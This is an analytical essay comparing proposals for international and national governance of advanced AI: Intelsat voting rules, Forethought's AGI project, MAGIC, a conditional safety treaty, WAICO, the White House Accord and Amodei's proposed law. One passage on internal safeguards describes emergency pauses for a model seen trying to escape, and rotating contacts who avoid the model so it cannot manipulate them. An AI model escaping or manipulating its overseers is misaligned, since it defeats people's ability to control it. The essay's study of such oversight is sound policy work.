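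Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellite system. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Any member or group with at least 1.5 percent got a seat on the governing committee. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Britain and West Germany together could supply these, but Canada, Australia and Japan together could not.

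For some of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could pass these decisions after 60 days even if Europe was united against them. The committee also couldn't meet unless members holding 8.5 points beyond the American share attended, so the allies could halt business by staying away. Forethought's AGI plan has the weighted votes but neither of these rules.

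COMSAT had a conflict of interest because it managed the satellites and, as the American signatory, also cast the country's 61 votes on the committee that supervised it. The allies had some protection, since COMSAT needed 12.5 more votes from them even to set its own pay. An AI company that both ran the joint project and influenced the American vote would have a similar conflict.

The interim agreement required its members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) capped each member at 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system, and divided any excess equally among the other governors. It also allowed an important decision to pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three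 governors, whatever their votes. The United States therefore lost its veto and could block a decision only with three other governors on its side. COMSAT's management contract ran for six more years, and a director general took over its role.

### What Intelsat's record shows about AI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, as proof that countries can build a strategic technology together. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, five years after it began, and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. The United States could have built the system alone but chose to share it, and later accepted a smaller share of the vote. In practice, Intelsat's interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

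Intelsat also influenced which satellite technology was adopted. AT&T had been working on satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. The US government used Intelsat to promote satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because poorer countries could use them more cheaply. Forethought hopes that an AGI project could favour safer uses of AI in a similar way.

This is only one success, though, and it came under easier conditions. In 1964 the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for control over the early decisions. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its lead in AI grows. The draft AGI treaty could postpone permanent rules until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the other members might have nothing left to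 bargain with.

Intelsat's history is very weak evidence of how a similar committee would handle a dangerous AI model. Intelsat never had to stop an outsider from building satellites. The Soviet Union started a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it did little harm because it stayed small. A secret AGI project could do much more harm. Armed forces also built their own satellites outside Intelsat, whereas an AGI project would produce military and civilian capabilities in the same model. Finally, a bad decision by Intelsat's committee could waste money or leave a region without telephone lines, but it could not kill a country's population.

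In one respect, America's partners are in a stronger position than they were in the 1960s, when its satellite technology did not depend on allies. America now needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get the best chips. Forethought suggests that its partners could refuse to supply it or threaten to build a rival AGI. It thinks such threats would become realistic mainly if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, which it considers less likely than their seeing AI as merely comparable to electricity or the internet.

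### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban elsewhere

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a more cautious project. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud companies to refuse training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. AI for narrow tasks, such as reading medical scans, could continue.

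The MAGIC laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to rebuild them in a form that people could understand and control. It would move on to stronger models only after proving the current ones safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, whereas the American majority in Forethought's plan could order the next training run anyway.

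But somebody must decide what counts as proof, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule for that decision. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. *Taking control* (2023), which develops the same idea, would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. MIRI's doubt about the head of an international laboratory also applies to those leaders and experts.

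Security measures make a joint project harder to supervise. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a laboratory called MAGIC, whose computers would have no connection to the internet and whose scientists would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives and possible prison for leaks. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They want nearly every country to join a ban on building advanced AI elsewhere, but only a few to have access to the most advanced research. Most members would get a share of the laboratory's discoveries in return, but they could not inspect it and would have to rely on its reports.

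Like any compute limit, MAGIC's would go out of date, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that it would have to keep falling. Members would then have more and more computers to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several international proposals, including Belfield's plan for an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies, rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

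### Safeguards inside the project

Neither plan explains in much detail how staff would notice and stop something dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains this in detail for a project run by the American government, drawing on interviews with safety and governance experts.

| Safeguard | Who would operate it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
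| Reporting | Technical teams | Report on a fixed schedule, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a listed ability appears |
| Emergency pause | Any technical worker, or the president | Halt a training run through a designated contact |
| Oversight board | Civilian technical experts | Vote on whether each model may go on to the next stage |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Two separate internal teams | Examine how managers handle risk, and estimate the chance of catastrophe |
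| Geopolitics division | A specialised office | Track rivals and prepare for theft, military threats or a seizure of power from within |
| Verification project | A dedicated research team | Develop ways to check compliance with future treaties |
| Limits on automated research | The board | Set boundaries on what AI researchers may do |

The board would vote before a model was trained, after its initial training, before staff used it internally and before it gained any new permission. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. The project would therefore stop if the board was absent or divided. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such pauses to be necessary, because nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

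Emergency pauses work faster because a junior engineer who saw a model trying to escape could have the run halted at once, much like a worker stopping the production line at a Toyota factory. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power and mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

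Every pause order, even the president's, would go through the one contact on duty. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and avoid the model during their turns, so that it couldn't manipulate them. But a contact who was asleep or bribed could block any pause order, whether it came from an engineer or the president. Giving a second person the same authority would guard against this with little extra effort.

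An international project couldn't copy all of this. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its legal authority, but an international project would need a treaty to do that. Forethought's list of major decisions also doesn't include the appointment of safety experts, so the United States could choose the whole board with its 52 percent. Adding those appointments to the list would give the allies some influence over training, where they currently have almost none.

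### Doubts about bureaucracy and poor decisions

Forethought worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one. It might fall behind competitors, or its incompetence might let AI take over. More participants would also make secrets harder to keep. Compared with well-regulated private companies, it would concentrate more power in one place and might innovate less. (Forethought also considers the possibility that the project would turn into a world government.)

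Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) replies that the allies would influence only a few decisions, while the United States led from day to day. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about delay, but it does much less about incompetence, because the quality of daily management would depend on whichever administration held power in Washington. If that administration ignored a warning during training, the allies could refuse to deploy the model or use their kill switches, but they couldn't replace the managers.

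Hausenloy and colleagues worry that MAGIC would make safety research slower and less inventive if it were a single laboratory. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction, but more sites would mean more places to guard and more managers to trust. They recommend selecting staff for expertise, checking them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and keeping as much international balance as possible, but they don't say who would do the selecting.

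Forethought has become less sure that the world needs such a project. The plan's author now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people intend. Forethought published the work unfinished and doesn't currently plan to continue it. It still sees value in having a design ready, because a sudden political change could lead governments to set up a project in a hurry. They might then copy the draft treaty as it stands, without the founders' veto.

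## The case for a worldwide treaty organisation

MIRI's newer draft puts two governments in charge of the agreement, and Forethought's plan starts with nine founding countries. With either plan, more than 180 countries would live under rules that others wrote. Supporters of a worldwide treaty organisation think this is unfair. They also think it would leave gaps, since an agreement among a few countries doesn't stop dangerous work in the rest.

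Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the argument about fairness at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when he called for any lasting arrangement to give every state a meaningful stake, regardless of what AI models, money or weapons it has (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Fairness could also help in practice, because Indonesia or Kenya would probably accept a ruling against a Chinese company more readily from a body in which they had a vote than from an American-led club.

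One argument for a worldwide organisation is that AI crosses borders easily, so national rules leave gaps. Jianyun Huang, a law scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, warns in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that developers will move to whichever country has the weakest rules. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that chips pass through many countries before they reach a data centre, so no country can track them alone.

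Hardly any countries can build the most advanced AI now, but a treaty may eventually need the others to join too, because the compute required may fall. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a system that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in ten years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's newer draft leaves outside monitored facilities, could do that in about a week, and almost any country could host them. This is a better argument for wide membership in ten years than for wide membership now. A small treaty could expand later, although countries may be less willing to join once others have settled the rules.

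### Panels, standards and inspectors

A worldwide body could do several different jobs, and some of them need much less agreement than others.

A scientific panel is the least demanding option, and the UN already has one. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a group of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects (Pan 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*). The panel reports each year to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI policy. The Dialogue meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can't give orders, but if superintelligence really would escape control, a trusted panel might persuade leaders that they had less to gain from racing alone. Its influence depends heavily on whether governments trust the people who choose its members. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice that the panel should cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, so that more countries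 take an interest.

A standards body writes common technical rules. Huang's example is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose standards nearly every country follows even though it doesn't rely on sanctions. Under Article 38 of its founding treaty, a country that departs from a standard only has to notify the organisation. An AI body could likewise require governments to declare when they depart from its standards, for instance by letting companies release models without outside testing.

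Aviation is easier to coordinate than AI, though. A country whose airports ignore common rules mostly harms itself, because foreign airlines may stop landing there. A country that ignores the rules in the AI race may come out ahead, so requiring it to disclose its noncompliance is a weak deterrent. A common format for reporting AI incidents could spread as ICAO's standards did, but a limit on training compute probably couldn't.

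Scholefield and colleagues review a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues to link AI standards to trade. The proposed International AI Organisation would certify countries that met its standards. To keep their certificates, those countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

An inspectorate checks compliance on site, and Balakrishnan cited the IAEA as a precedent. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check on AI, followed by remote sensing such as satellite images, then inspections, and finally monitoring built into chips. They see a case for international inspectors because rival governments would distrust each other's inspectors. The IAEA's record of getting states to comply is mixed.

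### Framework conventions

Many supporters want to begin with a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets out aims, principles and institutions and leaves the exact duties to later agreements called protocols. A state can join the convention and decide separately about each protocol.

The best-known framework convention is the UN's climate convention, which took effect in 1994. It set the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and created a conference of the parties that could adopt protocols. Villalobos and Maas, two legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, favour this form for AI because duties can be precise where governments agree and know enough, and vague where they don't. They also warn that a convention could stay vague for ever. To prevent this, they suggest listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each,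 and deciding early who will verify compliance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a convention with nine possible protocols.

Worldwide treaties have produced binding limits at very different speeds. Governments agreed on the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. Those limits applied only to industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. For the ozone layer, governments agreed on a framework in 1985 and a protocol in 1987, and binding limits were in force by 1989. A few companies make most advanced AI, just as a few made most ozone-depleting chemicals. But the chemical companies could switch to substitutes, while a developer that gives up advanced AI has nothing comparable to sell.

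The Council of Europe already has a *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, studied the negotiations and found that governments had accepted binding duties but made trade-offs to reach consensus. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so the convention would do little to slow a military race.

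### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let developers train very large models on condition that public auditors don't find the risk unacceptable. They think it would have to include the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. (Huang would leave military AI to separate treaties.) It would work as follows:

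1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, set a threshold of training compute and revise it over time. They may add other measures.
2. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses, which makes it harder for a developer to cross the threshold unnoticed.
3. An institute or another public body tests any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
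4. Accredited private auditors examine the developer's security and the way it manages risk.
5. The institutes may ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for comparison, aim for less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation.
6. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must make sure that its development pauses.

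The proposal doesn't specify a threshold. Other plans that Scholefield and colleagues review suggest limits from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Unlike MAGIC, this treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

The institutes would decide when the risk had become unacceptable, but Scholefield and colleagues don't say how many of them must agree, which would matter a great deal. In early 2025 there were seven such institutes, in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Suppose each of them recognises a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly judges a harmless one dangerous 10 percent of the time, independently of the others.

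| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 52% |
| Four of the seven | 97% | 0.3% |
| All seven | 21% | Almost zero |

A majority vote is clearly the best of these if the institutes judge independently, but they probably wouldn't. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to accept its results. In practice, the American institute would judge American models. China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had found five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them.

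It is also unclear what happens if the institutes can't decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, they "should be convinced" that it poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that doubt would stop development. But states are to act only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development would continue in the meantime. On the second reading, a slow or captured institute could allow development to continue by never reaching a conclusion.

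Doubt would be common, because tests can't yet show that a model is safe. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations can't serve as certificates of safety. Luca Righetti, an AI policy researcher, points out that a poor score on a test of dangerous abilities is fairly reassuring, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. A model that answers hard questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs do better with the model. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe.

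National governments would have to carry out the pause after a finding of unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues set no penalty for a government that refuses, and they don't say how long a pause would last or who could end it. If the American institute found that an American model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty would depend on the US government stopping an American company, possibly while a Chinese competitor kept going.

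### What governments proposed in 2026

Singapore's proposal was more tentative than the headlines suggested. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt. Instead, he wanted thorough testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He suggested the world may need a body to set common technical standards for AI, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telephone and digital networks. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked the Assembly for a common legal framework.

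Finland and Norway led a more demanding appeal the same week. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that the Netherlands supported it and that the United States and China did not. According to Garekar, the signatories, who included the EU and Singapore, wanted binding international oversight by governments instead of letting companies regulate themselves.

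In November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a risk framework with independent oversight. He can't create one himself, because member states would have to grant any new powers, and the American government opposes global rules for AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than any of these governments by founding an organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. WAICO is outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the ceremony.

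Eight more countries, including Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at the end of July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

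WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and help it develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its plans are mostly about development. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) describes three priorities: training and technical help for developing countries, projects that match countries' needs with what others can supply, and support for the UN's role in governing AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software.

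Sun and Zhou also report an assurance that joining WAICO won't unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development. That probably makes it easier to recruit members, but it also suggests that WAICO is unlikely to stop a dangerous training run.

The full text of WAICO's founding agreement could not be found, so it is unclear how members will fund the organisation or settle disputes. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes its main organs and voting rules (Magliveras 2026). It has only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council appears to include every member, so it is closer to a conference of the parties than to the IAEA's 35-seat Board. It elects a chairperson, whose powers the agreement doesn't define.

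The Council needs two-thirds of all members present for a quorum. It tries to reach consensus and, if every effort fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 will make a quorum, and 18 votes, from fewer than half the members, would be enough for a decision at a meeting of that size. Thirteen absences would prevent any decision, and Magliveras expects these rules to cause some trouble in the early stages. China has no veto under the rules, so it would need other ways to control the outcome, such as its influence over members that want its technology.

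In June, before the signing, Guey and colleagues considered three possible roles for WAICO: a competitor to Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree on a common position before negotiating elsewhere. They thought the third role fitted the evidence best, and the membership since July is consistent with that view.

### Does wide membership weaken a treaty?

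Critics of worldwide bodies expect a large membership to produce weak duties and slow decisions. Under a unanimity rule, each added member makes agreement harder to reach. If each member has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, two members both accept it about 90 percent of the time. The chance that all members accept falls to 14 percent with 38 members and is practically zero with all 193 members of the UN.

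Majority voting removes most of that problem and allows quick decisions, but outvoted states may ignore the results or, as the United States and China might, refuse to join at all. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* associates unanimity with slow decisions, but also with high compliance and with states being more willing to join because others can't exploit them.

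The comparison by Guey and colleagues allows a rough test of whether open bodies are weaker. They scored the fifteen bodies and instruments out of five for their organisational parts, and rated how widely each admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The four that are open to every state average 2.0 of the five parts, and the other eleven average 2.9.

This apparent support for the critics depends on two Chinese initiatives, WAICO itself and a 2023 declaration, which scored one point each. The other two open cases, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's panel and dialogue, scored three each, slightly above the average for the closed cases. WAICO would score higher now because its members have since signed an agreement with voting rules. The score also counts organisational parts rather than measuring the strength of duties, so UNESCO's recommendation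 gets three points even though it is not binding.

Guey and colleagues also measured what each body cares about. They rated its emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of the ratings:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's panel and dialogue 0. The scale is lopsided because three ratings count on one side and two on the other, so a body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether other readers would score the documents differently, and that more than a hundred such bodies exist. Still, in their results, the bodies most concerned with safety tend to have fewer members. A worldwide organisation that put safety first would be new, and developing countries might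 want something in return for joining.

Supporters of a worldwide treaty organisation have suggested incentives. Huang wants richer members to pay into a fund for technology transfer and to share a pool of computing power. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives are shared benefits and trade.

Supporters of a worldwide treaty can also use protocols to answer the criticism that its duties would be weak. Every state could join a mild convention, while a smaller group also signed a protocol with strict limits on training. This would get the strict rules written sooner, but states that don't want them, which could include the United States and China, could sign only the convention and still attend every meeting.

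Trade restrictions could discourage states from staying out of the treaty, and wider membership would make them more effective. Suppose a state that raced would lose 4 in the two-state game if the whole world stopped trading AI products with it. Members with half the world's AI trade could impose a loss of 2, which would deter racing only if the chance of detection were above 50 percent. Members with 90 percent of the trade could impose a loss of 3.6, so a 28 percent chance of detection would be enough. Much therefore depends on the two leading countries. If either joined, the members could put real pressure on the other. If both stayed out, the members would have to give up the best models and chips to punish them, and might well decide that this hurt themselves more.

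## The case for leaving authority with national governments

A ban, a joint project and a worldwide treaty would all need the United States to take part. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said the United States would encourage AI and watch it closely while trying to keep its lead.

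Some people would leave authority with national governments because they believe a strong central body is unattainable, and Trump's speech is good evidence for that view. Others believe such a body would be dangerous, because nobody could restrain it once it controlled the most powerful technology in the world. If American politics changed, people with only the first objection might want a central body, while those with the second would have more reason to worry.

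Some people who want more oversight of AI also want national governments to do most of it. Friederike Schüür, a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Stokel-Walker that governments should handle whatever they can at national level. She wants the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders, for example by detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that every region should be able to scrutinise the AI systems it uses, instead of depending on a few private companies.

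National governments can also enforce rules more directly than an international body can. If the two players in the game were companies instead of states, each would still do better by racing, whatever the other did. But a national regulator can search a company's offices, and courts can fine the company, close its data centre or imprison its managers. The same government controls both the chance of detection and the penalty, whereas the IAEA relies on its members for any serious penalty.

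### The White House Accord

The American government has so far used very little of this power. On 29 September, a week after his speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six AI companies. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX.

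The two-page Accord has four layers of controls but originally had no dates. In December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
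| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assesses the controls independently | Company hires one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Receives reports from the others and oversees repairs | Meets by 31 January 2027 if possible |

This is faster than a treaty. The companies should have most of these arrangements in place four months after signing, while governments needed thirteen years to get from the climate convention to binding limits on emissions. But the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, so a company that breaks its promise risks little more than embarrassment. The companies have not firmly committed even to the board meeting, which they "will aim" to hold, according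 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The audits may also be easy to pass. Each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, and sets its own internal standards, so a company with weak controls could pass because they worked as designed. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might prevent this. The Accord doesn't limit training or let anyone block a model, and it doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

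Industry has opposed tougher American measures. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before their release. Trump put off signing it after investors and companies objected, and the order he later signed cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The task force that oversees the Accord is supposed to prevent overregulation and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

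### Amodei's plan for national law

Amodei signed the Accord but wants Congress to go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the developers of the most advanced models. He opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The law would have five parts:

1. Developers assess the risks of each advanced model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
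2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, like the examiners who supervise banks.
4. Developers wait before using a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.
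5. A qualified agency sets thresholds of capability, and blocks any model that passes one without matching safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the government's powers under the second and fifth parts would together come close to a licence to train. Amodei also considered limiting the compute that developers use for research, but prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Thresholds would demand more from officials than a compute limit would, because they are not a bright-line rule. To decide whether a model's safeguards match its abilities, an agency needs good tests and staff who can resist the company's arguments.

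The case for starting with national law is clearest for the waiting period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors and competitors. A law could impose the longer wait on every American developer at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it. Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even a short delay can be useful. Anthropic says that delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues.

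The wait may be too short. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, calls the 14-day version inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep using their older models for research during each wait.

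Agreement with China is a separate part of Amodei's approach. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) starts with evaluators inside companies, then has democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together. The United States would also seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Passing even a national law may be difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day, but it included no role for government. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Amodei therefore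 wants to preserve the power of American states to act. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules in most areas.

### How national institutes can share work

Governments that regulate separately can still share the cost of testing. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes. It has no director who can give a member orders. A network like this can divide the work in four steps:

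1. The institutes agree on common tests and try them on the same model, to find out whether they get the same results.
2. The institute with the best access to a new model, usually the one in the developer's own country, runs the full set of tests.
3. A second institute repeats some of them.
4. The others receive the results, and each government decides what to do about them.

If ten institutes each tested the same twelve models every year, they would run 120 evaluations. If one institute tested each model and another checked the results, they would need only 24. A captured institute could still report false results, but the checker might notice, and other governments wouldn't have to accept the captured institute's conclusions.

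Access to unreleased models is the main difficulty. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test on Llama 3.1, which Meta had published for anyone to download. Most leading American companies keep their best models private. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute, gets early access to some of them through voluntary agreements that it announced in May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. Either the developer or the American government could stop it from sharing sensitive results abroad. The other institutes would then have to wait for the model's release, which is too late to prevent an accident during training.

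### Certifying another country's regulator

States could also inspect each other's regulators instead of each other's companies. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed would have a central organisation do this, but governments can do it without one. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, assesses whether foreign aviation regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from its country can't start new routes to the United States. Mexico's regulator lost its top rating in 2021 and recovered it in 2023.

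For AI, a group of states would first agree on what a competent regulator must do, such as test large models before release and investigate incidents. Officials from several members would then visit each country's regulator, read its files and watch it at work. If the regulator passed, companies from its country could sell AI services and buy advanced chips throughout the group. If it failed, members would restrict that trade until it improved, much as members of the ozone treaty restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

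Using panels keeps the number of reviews manageable. If 20 states each reviewed all the others, they would need 380 reviews, but if one panel reviewed each state, they would need only 20. Panels also make it harder for two lax governments to certify each other as a favour.

The restrictions would be harder to enforce than those in aviation, because an aircraft can't land unseen. If Germany certified Brazil but not Russia, a Russian model could reach German customers through a Brazilian company, so members would have to trace who trained each model. They could do this for large cloud services, but a developer who published a model's weights could reach users everywhere without trading. Restrictions on chips would probably hurt such a developer more than restrictions on models.

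### One organisation or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to compare one central organisation with many separate bodies. They found that a central organisation has more political power, and that it is more efficient because governments don't have to pay for duplicate bodies or send diplomats to all of them. Smaller countries benefit most, because they have few diplomats to send.

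Central organisations can also be slow and brittle. Twenty-three countries began and finished the first round of world trade talks in 1947, but the Uruguay Round, which involved more than 120 countries, lasted from 1986 to 1994. A central body also has to trade off strict rules against wide membership, whereas if there are separate bodies, some can have strict rules and others can have wide membership.

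Separate bodies make it easier for states to take a dispute wherever they expect to win, which scholars call forum shopping. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency to trade talks, where they had more leverage. Forum shopping can also help states escape a body that has stopped working. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central organisation could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one that states couldn't later change might be worse.

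Whether national or international authority copes better with weak administration depends on where the danger arises. Suppose each regulator has a 20 percent chance, independent of the others, of being too weak to stop a dangerous model.

| Chance that... | One central regulator | Two national regulators | Ten national regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one is weak | 20% | 36% | 89% |
| all are weak | 20% | 4% | Almost zero |

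National regulation is well suited to faulty products, because a company needs approval in each country where it sells, so a competent regulator can at least protect its own citizens. It is poorly suited to a model that could escape during training, since the developer needs only one country with a weak regulator to train it.

The disadvantage is smaller while only two countries can train the most advanced models, and it will grow if more countries learn how. The regulators probably wouldn't be independent either, because the same few companies would lobby all of them.

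### A body that nobody could restrain

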